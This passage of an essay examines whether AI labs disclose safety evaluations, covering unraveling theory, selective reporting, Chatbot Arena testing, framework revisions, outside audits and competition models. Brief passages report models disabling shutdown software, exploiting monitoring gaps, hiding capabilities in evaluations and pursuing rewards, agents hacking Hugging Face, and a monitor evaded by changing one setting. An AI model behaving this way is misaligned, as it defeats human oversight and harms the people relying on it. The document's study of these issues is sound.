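Some Chinese companies became more open soon after Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count in October 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model that included evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to do this. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

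This is roughly how unraveling would look, with one large company moving first and making the others look worse. A public count that names nine companies also makes silence easy to see. But Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, credits other pressures, including the debate abroad about catastrophic risks and Chinese officials' plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. In September the government had also added loss of control to its AI safety framework. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to publish even if no customer asks, and the timing alone can't show whether the motive was expected regulation or embarrassment over the count.

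Tencent also announced Hy4 before its system card was ready. On 4 November, Tencent (2026) said it planned to release the model's weights and system cards in the coming days. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Customers waiting for the weights could expect the card at about the same time, so the delay mattered less than it would have for a model already in use.

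Several of these companies let anyone download their models, so outsiders can test them without the developer's cooperation, which limits what a company can conceal by not publishing. Independent tests in October found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, AsiaOne reports. A laboratory in Shanghai found early signs of similar behaviour in five leading downloadable models.

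### Labs that tested and labs that didn't

Customers should suspect a bad score if a lab tested a model and kept quiet, but if the lab never ran the test, they should worry about a danger that nobody has measured.

The SemiAnalysis count doesn't show how many of the 813 models without any safety disclosure were tested in private. The transparency index has the same limitation, because a company can miss the indicator on risk evaluation by not testing, by testing too late or by not publishing on time. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own transparency reports score considerably higher, so some low scores may reflect a lack of effort rather than an attempt to hide something.

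It is sometimes clearer whether an individual model was tested. An adviser to xAI said that Grok 4 had been tested, and a Google spokesperson said the same of the Deep Think update. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no numbers. GPT-4.1 is less clear, because OpenAI's explanation implies that it saw no need for a full frontier assessment but doesn't show how many smaller tests it ran.

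Safety test results for some Chinese models almost certainly exist outside the companies that made them. CAICT, a Chinese institute, tests models for safety every quarter, and in the last quarter of 2024 it tried various attacks on 16 models, including one from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, it doesn't publicly say which company got which score. The public therefore knows roughly how well the models did as a group, but can't reward the best company or avoid the worst.

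CAICT's assessments for 2026 could make silence more informative. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies register their models for tests in June and July, after which the institute issues certificates and publicises results. If it also published the list of companies that registered, customers could distinguish a company that took the test and got no certificate from one that never applied. If it names only the companies that passed, a company that failed could let people assume it had never applied.

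### What a real penalty would look like

Criticism shows that somebody noticed a missing report, but a penalty would have to take away more than the lab gained by staying silent or launching early. A large customer might refuse to use a model until the lab published the system card, or a government might make published results a condition of a contract. Such demands would be strong evidence that silence is penalised, even if the lab gave in at once and never lost a sale. But customers and governments often make them in private negotiations, so the public record may understate the pressure on labs.

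Sales figures could show whether customers avoid models without safety reports, even if no customer says so. Researchers could adapt the film study to compare how quickly customers adopt models with and without a report, allowing for price, capability and the size of the developer. They could also follow the same model over time. If the missing report had been putting customers off, usage should rise when the report appears, and rise more than it does for similar models in the same weeks. A reassuring report might also attract customers because of what it says, so the best test would be a late report with mediocre results. Under the theory of unraveling, even that report should increase usage, because customers had assumed something worse.

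Measuring the penalty for silence would be difficult with the data available now. There are only a few frontier releases each year, and labs choose which ones to leave undocumented. They may stay silent mainly when they expect customers not to care, just as studios may withhold films from critics when they expect fans to ignore reviews. In that case silence would appear to lose labs few customers, even if it would lose them many with other models. Share prices are unlikely to help much either, because one late model card would have little effect on the value of a company like Google.

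Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are evidence against the view that the market will force full disclosure. Both came from labs that usually publish safety results, and outsiders quickly noticed that results were missing. A small loss of sales could have gone unseen, but a customer who assumed the worst would have stopped using the models until the results came out, and no major customer publicly did so.

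## Whether published results can be checked

A customer who persuades a lab to publish a missing safety report still has to decide whether to believe it. Grossman and Milgrom avoided this problem by assuming that disclosures can be verified. Much of what AI labs publish is harder to verify. Many claims include nothing outsiders can test, and an accurate score can be misleading if the lab chose it from several.

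### How many claims outsiders can verify

*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. A reader could verify 21% of the claims using only the information released with them. The others failed mostly because their wording was ambiguous, the developer hadn't fully described the test, or readers had no access to something they would need to repeat it. The documents covered performance and reliability as well as safety.

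Safety claims may be harder to verify than other claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 24 reports by the benchmarking project HELM and 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Good evidence supported 38% of all claims but only 26% of safety claims, and 28% of safety claims had no support. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so these figures are a weaker guide to frontier labs than Chaudhury's.

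Unverifiable claims can be true, but they hinder unraveling. If customers can't tell a well-tested safeguard from one that is only described well, a lab with good safeguards can't use its results to stand out, and its rivals have less reason to publish theirs.

### Publishing the best of several scores

A score that anyone could reproduce may still mislead if the lab has others it didn't publish. Suppose a lab tests its safeguards in *k* settings, such as different languages or types of prompt. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a safer model. Customers will use the model in all these settings, so they want to know the average score, but the lab publishes only the best.

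The chance that all *k* scores fall below some value *x* is *x*ᵏ, so the chance that the best score exceeds *x* is 1 − *x*ᵏ. Averaging this over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives the average best score:

1 − 1/(*k* + 1) = *k*/(*k* + 1).

A lab that tests one setting publishes a score of 0.5 on average. If it tests four settings and publishes only the best score, it can expect to publish 0.8, and with nine settings 0.9, even though its model is no safer.

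Customers who know *k* can correct for this. If the best score is *m*, the unpublished scores are spread evenly between 0 and *m* and average *m*/2. The average of all the scores is therefore *m*(*k* + 1)/(2*k*).

| Settings tested | Average best score | Average worst score | Average of all scores if the best is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.44 |

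Customers who don't know *k* can't make this correction. Suppose half of all labs test one setting and half test nine, and a customer sees a score of 0.9. Labs that test nine settings publish scores close to 0.9 almost four times as often as labs that test one, so there is a 79% chance that this lab tested nine. The customer's best estimate of the lab's average score is 0.58. That is too high for a lab that tested nine settings, whose scores average 0.5, and much too low for a lab that tested only one and scored 0.9.

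A lab that ran a single test would like to prove that it ran no others. It can show customers the test it ran, but it has no obvious way to show that there were no others. Unraveling therefore requires customers to know how many scores there were, as well as to have hard evidence for each published score.

### When a low score is the reassuring one

A lab that wants to look safe prefers low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. It could run a test several times and report only the lowest score. If scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of four averages 0.2 and the lowest of nine averages 0.1. But the lab can also get a low score without running many tests, by putting less effort into trying to elicit the capability.

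Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 20% of its attempts. It scores 20% if testers give it one attempt at each task, but about 89% if they give it ten independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them works. Both figures are accurate, but the second better reflects what a patient attacker could do.

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities proves only that the model didn't do the dangerous task during that test, so it is weaker evidence than a high score, which proves that the model can do it. Even when a lab publishes a low score without lying or hiding anything, outsiders can judge it only if they know how hard the testers tried to get the model to do the task.

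A clean result can also mislead the lab itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites research showing that models can hide dangerous capabilities during an evaluation. It also describes an Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that had learned to pursue rewards. The company's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment, but the model was very willing to take part in a simulated cyberattack. If Anthropic had relied on those tests alone, it could have published a wrong conclusion in good faith.

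### What reports on biological and chemical tests leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks that the three researchers had helped write. For most tests, two of them separately judged whether the report met each criterion. All three then settled disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

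Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. The best-documented single test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of the 23 at least partly, the best in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Labs could therefore improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another. For example, Google was the only one of the three labs to give margins of error for a virology test, but also the only one to leave out human scores.

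None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no description of what results would have changed the lab's conclusion. For instance, Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it required simple facts or detailed plans. Labs may have had security reasons for some of these omissions. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the sensitive parts removed, and showing the full elicitation details to an outside party who can vouch for them.

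Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how dangerous it was. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

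The format of a test also matters. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI wasn't necessarily trying to hide anything, because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote the report.

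Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other labs' reports at the time were probably worse. They also think reporting has improved over the years, and a check of reports from late 2026 might find fewer gaps.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Outsiders rarely catch a lab running many tests and publishing only one, because the evidence is usually inside the company. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several versions of a model there under false names and make only one public.

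Singh and colleagues collected a sample of the site's match-ups between January and March 2025 and identified 27 anonymous models from Meta and ten from Google. Meta's 27 were all tested in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. They found no anonymous models from academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could submit several versions.

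They also tried the method, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say their interest began when one of those models seemed to get too few votes.

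LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. But a company still benefits from that noise if it can publish the higher of the two scores. The more serious disagreement is about how much it benefits. Singh and colleagues reported inconsistent results from their simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the spread of scores in the simulations was arbitrary, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that even this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

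LMArena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if the developer then releases the version that did best. But in April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters, which differed from the one people could download. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

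The leaderboard has since changed its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that a company tested anonymously gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena had planned this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. A company that wants a score just before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will sell, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods.

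These rules deal with lucky scores and swapped models, but they don't reveal *k*. Companies can still test several versions in private, and Arena gives the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

The leaderboard measures what users like rather than how safe a model is. Selective reporting could do more damage in safety testing, because a lucky leaderboard score falls as new votes come in, while other organisations seldom repeat the tests in a system card.

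### Safety promises that change without notice

Readers can also compare a lab's results with the tests it promised in its safety framework, if they can keep track of those promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of these frameworks from 12 developers and traced the commitments through 12 revisions. The paper counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it or how firmly it binds the lab.

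Labs published some explanation for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of those changes, a reader could not have learned from the explanation both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30% of the changes, the explanation didn't mention even the general type of commitment. The other four revisions, all by xAI, came with no explanation.

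Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Labs left 70% of these changes unidentified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In the new version, it referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

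Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, which no other lab in Zhu's collection has done. It did not publish one for its largest revision, the move to version 3.0. By the stricter measure, its explanation of that revision did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

Zhu's percentages depend on many judgments about wording. An AI model made the first pass, Zhu decided the disputed cases, and no other person classified the changes independently. When other AI models reclassified a sample, they often disagreed about whether a lab had fully or only partly announced a change, but they found that most changes were weakenings. Zhu doesn't claim that labs hid the changes on purpose, and suggests that the people who write the explanations may just be more enthusiastic about what they added.

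The frameworks contain promises rather than test results, but unannounced edits to them make missing results harder to spot. If a lab quietly drops a test from its framework, it can leave the result out of its next system card and still keep every promise in the current version.

### Registering tests in advance

A lab could remove much of the doubt about *k* by announcing its tests before it runs them. The announcement would have to list the model versions, the settings, the number of attempts and the score that would cause concern. If the lab announced nine tests and published three results, customers would know that six were missing and could assume the worst about them.

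Arena already does something similar for models on general release. Once it starts testing one, nobody can pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end.

A lab could get around registration by running the tests privately first and then registering only the ones that went well. This is harder if the lab has to register before it finishes training the model, or if an outsider runs the tests. The lab also shouldn't be able to edit the list quietly, which Zhu's findings suggest is a real risk. A dated copy held by someone else would prevent that, and a marked-up copy of each revision would let readers see legitimate changes.

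Reed and colleagues want labs to announce in advance what evidence would make them conclude that a model is more dangerous than expected. OpenAI already sets such thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes them for individual tests, but neither explained in its spring 2025 report how a different mix of results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues don't think the thresholds need to be binding, since the science is young and labs should be able to change their minds. Even a loose prediction would make it easier to notice when a lab reinterprets an alarming score.

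### Standard reporting forms

A standard form makes each published result easier to check, because it has fields for the details needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues combined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had provided none of these settings and the outside parties about 17% of them.

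Where more than one organisation reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Without the test settings, a reader can't tell whether a developer has exaggerated its score or just run the test differently.

A form reveals *k* only if it includes a question about it. STREAM includes questions about how many times the lab ran each test and whether results differed under other conditions. Labs answer these questions themselves, so the form can't prove that they ran no other tests. But the questions make selection riskier, because a lab can publish only its best score without lying, but it can't truthfully write "one run" after nine runs. Grossman's argument assumes that sellers don't lie, and a direct question makes it much clearer when they do.

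Templates work best for standard tests. In discussions summarised by UK AISI, government evaluators were unsure how flexible a template should be, since evaluations vary so widely. A template designed for multiple-choice questions wouldn't help much with open-ended attacks on a safeguard. STREAM covers only benchmarks, not attacks by human testers or experiments on how much a model helps people.

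### Letting outsiders in

An evaluator who can see a lab's records could count the lab's tests and look at its unpublished results, but few evaluators get that much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an outside audit could provide. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the best existing practice reached the first level and that the top two were not yet feasible.

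Evaluators have since gained better access by working inside the companies. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. METR found a flaw that nobody could have found by reading a system card. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing one setting was enough to avoid it.

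Evaluators inside a lab could also test earlier versions of a model, whereas outsiders normally see only the released version. Signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, can increase during training and then disappear, so testing only the released version would miss them.

The lab still has a lot of control over what evaluators find. It can invite them when it expects good news, limit what they look at, or choose evaluators who are likely to be lenient. Choosing the most favourable of four evaluators inflates a result just as choosing the best of four scores does. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from looking for the most favourable evaluator, along with disclosure of financial ties. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to them.

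Funding can also make outsiders less independent. Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test built by the research group Epoch AI, and that both organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised its score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the questions. A forum post called *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations, none of them dependent on a single funder, run every benchmark that a lab reports at a release. Labs could also share their private tests with outsiders, who could run them on several companies' models without publishing the questions.

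Even a well-intentioned investigation can be too small. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

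### Publishing without the lab's consent

Giving outside evaluators access does little for the public if the lab can veto their report. Labs will sometimes give up that veto, as they did for METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information, and none of them had the right to approve the final text.

The companies kept other rights, however. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report, each company could remove claims about itself at an earlier stage. Any company could also have withdrawn, and METR would then have treated it as if it had never taken part. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether another saw its results and left.

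OpenAI had broader powers over the report on the Hugging Face hack and could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation and its terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states on its first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers can't check this, but they can rely on METR's word instead of OpenAI's, and METR would damage its reputation if the statement proved false.

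*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and control the text, while labs keep a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Dario Amodei has proposed similar limits, under which a lab could remove material that is commercially sensitive or bad for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Labs and evaluators are likely to argue about what counts as commercially sensitive, since an embarrassing safety result can easily cost a lab sales. Letting evaluators say publicly that a cut was important would at least discourage labs from removing more than the rule allows.

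A lab that gives up its veto over publication before testing begins can't choose what to publish based on the results. A lab can still refuse to sign such an agreement, but customers can see the refusal, and it is harder to explain away than a missing score because they know the lab was asked. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. If the contracts let those evaluators publish bad results as freely as good ones, other labs will have to explain why their contracts don't.

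## Whether competition raises or lowers disclosure

When a lab publishes a bad safety result, its rivals can publish their own or let it take the criticism alone. In the simplest version of the unraveling argument, the number of rivals a seller has doesn't affect what it discloses. Later economists found that competition can either raise or lower disclosure. Rivals may expose what a lab hides, but they may also give it new reasons to hide things.

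### How rivals expose each other

Suppose two labs compete for one customer, and each knows how well both models resist attacks. Each lab will publish any fact that makes its own model look better than the other's, so the customer learns the facts even without treating silence as a bad sign. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, list a 1986 paper by Milgrom and Roberts among the models in which competition between parties with verifiable evidence can lead them to disclose more of it.

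The argument holds only when the two labs want opposite things, and sometimes they don't. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) takes an example from Milgrom and Roberts about a cigarette maker whose product is less addictive than its rivals'. The company may still keep quiet, because the claim would remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. A lab whose model deceives users less often than other models has a similar problem. Publishing the comparison might win customers from rivals, but might also put customers off AI altogether.

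The labs also have to know the facts about each other. A lab can test a rival's model only after it goes on sale, and it can't read the rival's internal results.

A rival may exaggerate, too. In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, sources can misreport, but bigger distortions hurt them more. A second source with the opposite bias challenges the first one's distortions and adds some of its own. The audience gains if misreporting hurts the second source enough. But a very sceptical audience can do better with a single source, because that source already gives it almost all the information. A lab's criticism of a competitor is therefore most useful when other people can repeat the test.

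Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested in the laboratory how competition affects disclosure, using a version of the number game described earlier, in which a sender can show or hide a secret number from 1 to 5. Some receivers faced one sender, while others faced two senders with separate numbers, guessed both numbers and chose the sender they preferred. The preferred sender had a 75% chance of being the one who earned money in that round.

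Senders disclosed middling results more often when they had a rival. Those with a 2 showed it 41% of the time with a rival and 25% without one. For those with a 3, the figures were 85% and 71%. Receivers earned more because they saw more numbers, but they didn't become noticeably more suspicious of hidden ones. Competition can therefore increase disclosure even if customers remain too trusting. But senders in this game paid nothing to publish and didn't set prices, and introducing either publishing costs or price-setting can reverse the result.

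### How price competition keeps firms silent

*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that competition can prevent full disclosure even when publishing is free. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009) describes an earlier version of the model, in which two firms know the quality of both products and some buyers care more about quality than others. The better firm always publishes its quality, but the weaker firm does so only if its quality is neither very low nor very close to its rival's.

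If the two products are almost equally good and buyers knew it, the firms would have to cut their prices until they earned very little. The weaker firm does better by staying silent, letting buyers think its product is worse than it is, and selling it at a low price to those who care less about quality. A law that made both firms publish would increase competition and benefit buyers at the firms' expense.

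In this model, a lab can withhold even quite a good result. If a leak shows that a lab hid a respectable score, the lab may have been trying to avoid a price war. But this explanation works only if safety results affect what customers will pay for AI models, and capability probably affects that much more.

Levin and colleagues study firms that know only their own quality and have to pay to publish it. Suppose two labs sell one model each, and each model's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. All customers prefer higher quality, but personal tastes also draw them to one model or the other. Publishing costs 0.1, in the same units as the price.

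Suppose a lab has a quality of 0.6, but customers would value its model at about 0.3 if it stayed silent. It could publish and raise its price from 0.93 to 1.03 on average and its market share from 47% to 52%. Its income would rise by 0.098, slightly less than the cost of publishing, so it stays silent. The gain is small partly because the rival would respond by cutting its price from 1.07 to 0.97.

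Now suppose one company owns both models and customers value each at 0.3. If the company proves that one is worth 0.6, it can raise the price of both because no rival can undercut it. It gains about 0.16, so it publishes the proof.

The thresholds follow from the same reasoning. In the model, a lab earns (3 + *d*)²/18, where *d* is the customers' estimate of its quality minus their estimate of its rival's. A lab at the threshold *t* can raise the estimate of its own quality from *t*/2 to *t* by publishing, while the estimate for its rival averages 1/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost *c* gives

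*t*(5 + 1.5*t*)/36 = *c*.

For a company that owns both models, the corresponding equation for the better one is

*t*/4 + *t*²/32 = *c*.

When *c* is 0.1, the two thresholds are 0.61 and 0.38.

| | Two competing labs | One owner of both models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality above which the better model's result comes out | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Chance that customers see at least one result | 63% | 85% |
| Chance that customers see both results | 15% | 26% |
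| Average number of published results | 0.78 | 1.11 |

Levin and colleagues find that customers would gain from even more disclosure, but society would be better off with less because publishing uses resources. They also find that firms would disclose less than is best for society if they had to commit to a rule for what to publish before knowing their results. A lab that promises in advance what it will publish may therefore promise too little.

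*Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* also concludes that competing firms reveal less than a monopolist, and that a firm that discloses first reveals less than it would if both firms disclosed at the same time. The second finding is a problem for the idea of a race to the top, which relies on one lab going first.

In other models, competition raises disclosure. Janssen and Teteryatnikova argue, in an abstract posted by Sokol, that competition restores unraveling when products suit different tastes rather than differ in quality. Levin and colleagues mention models in which competition increases disclosure because managers care about their share price, or because customers aren't sure whether a firm has any information.

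### Whether publishing or hiding costs more

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) explains much of this disagreement by whether it costs a sender more to publish evidence or to hide it. In the model, several senders may hold separate evidence about the same question. If publishing is costly, each sender publishes less when the others publish more. If hiding is costly, because a whistleblower might expose it or a regulator might punish it, each sender publishes more when the others do. If neither is costly, how much each sender publishes doesn't depend on the others.

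Competition's effect on disclosure depends on how a lab that is indifferent between publishing and hiding its evaluations expects other people's evidence to change customers' opinion of it. When publishing has drawbacks of its own, this lab is better than customers assume. It expects other evidence to raise their opinion, so it has less reason to publish. When the drawbacks come from hiding, the indifferent lab is worse than customers assume, and it gains less by hiding because it expects other evidence to lower their opinion anyway.

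The same reasoning applies if the other evidence comes from an independent tester. Return to the example in which a lab has a 50% chance of holding a result, and suppose a tester has an even chance of discovering and publishing the lab's true score. Customers who see nothing from either of them estimate the score at *V*. If publishing costs *c*, the lab at the threshold *t* does equally well either way:

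*t* − *c* = *t*/2 + *V*/2, which gives *V* = *t* − 2*c*.

Without the tester, the condition would be *V* = *t* − *c*. The tester therefore has the same effect on the lab as doubling the cost of publishing. Likewise, if hiding costs money instead, the tester in effect doubles that cost.

| Cost to the lab | Threshold without a tester | Threshold with a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
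| Neither costs anything | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

A tester can even leave customers worse informed. If publishing costs 0.1 and customers know that every lab has a result, a tester raises the score below which labs withhold their results from 0.2 to 0.4. The tester reveals half of the withheld scores, so customers don't know a fifth of all scores, as before. But those scores now range from 0 to 0.4 instead of 0 to 0.2, so customers' estimates are less accurate.

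This model fits competing AI labs best when their evidence bears on a shared question, such as whether a common training method makes AI systems deceptive, and less well when each lab's test concerns only its own product. For policy, the model implies that adding testers or rivals works best when hiding results already has serious consequences. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. AI labs that hide results face some risk of leaks and penalties, but nobody has measured whether that risk outweighs what they would lose by publishing.

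### Health insurers in the 1990s

American health insurers provide a test of how competition affects disclosure. Jin studied about 900 health maintenance organizations, or HMOs, which limit the doctors their patients can see. From 1991, HMOs could apply for accreditation from an independent body, the NCQA, which published its decisions, including refusals. Applying cost $10,000, and preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs were taking part, though they covered 69% of HMO patients.

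Jin compared counties with different numbers of HMOs, controlling for income, health risks, state regulation and other factors. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one apply, and the first application came earlier. But a smaller share of their HMOs applied overall, and these counties were less likely to have every HMO apply. An HMO with one more competitor was 10% less likely to make its first application at any given time.

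Jin argues that HMOs used accreditation to stand out, which works less well once several competitors have it. Customers seemed to respond to overall ratings but not to detailed measures, so a second accredited HMO couldn't easily distinguish itself from the first. If AI customers behave the same way, competition may produce one or two labs known for thorough safety reports and leave the rest with little reason to copy them.

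HMOs in the same county might have made similar or different choices because of local conditions that Jin couldn't observe. To account for this, Jin looked at how competitors' sister companies behaved in other parts of the country. HMOs with few competitors still tended to make the same choice as their rivals, and those with many tended to make the opposite one. Jin warns that the study doesn't prove that competition reduces disclosure, because HMOs that were willing to disclose may have preferred to enter areas with fewer rivals.

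As many as half of the HMOs in the NCQA's quality-reporting programme also stopped releasing their scores in 1998 and 1999, according to a *Journal of the American Medical Association* study summarised by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Poor-quality plans were more than three times as likely to stop as the best ones. Withholding scores was therefore a sign of poor quality, as Milgrom's buyer would have assumed, but many plans still withheld them.

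### Safety grades for nine AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index compared nine competing AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against one another, and the institute averaged their grades.

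| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | D | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | 0.47 | F | D- |
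| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | D- |

The risk-assessment grades are the most relevant to safety evaluations because they cover dangerous-capability tests, outside testing, and how openly companies describe their elicitation. Information sharing is a broader category that includes lobbying and the publication of system prompts.

Some of the weaker companies' grades fell, which suggests that competition is not pushing every company towards fuller disclosure. Z.ai slipped to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek both fell to an F, though Meta improved from a D to a D+. The table in the index also shows a small drop for OpenAI, but the text still gives the company a C+. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

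None of the companies ran a trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Competition does little to fill these shared gaps, because customers who want the missing evidence have no better supplier to switch to.

The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approach dangerous limits. Some now make their actions depend on what competitors do. Reviewers feared this would encourage a race to the bottom, since each lab can point to another's lower standards.

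A lab that pauses alone could lose its position in the market, but it usually loses much less by publishing a result. The version of Anthropic's policy that dropped its pause commitment came with more detailed public risk reporting. But a lab could also use its rivals' silence as an excuse to withhold results.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of competition. Jin could compare counties with two insurers and counties with ten, but the nine AI companies compete in much the same market, and nobody can observe how they would behave with fewer rivals. Reporting laws were also coming into force while the companies were updating their policies. The index had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the winter, so a company could get a lower grade without disclosing any less. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices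 or just doesn't publish what it does.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published safety tests of the other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for, among other things, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests.

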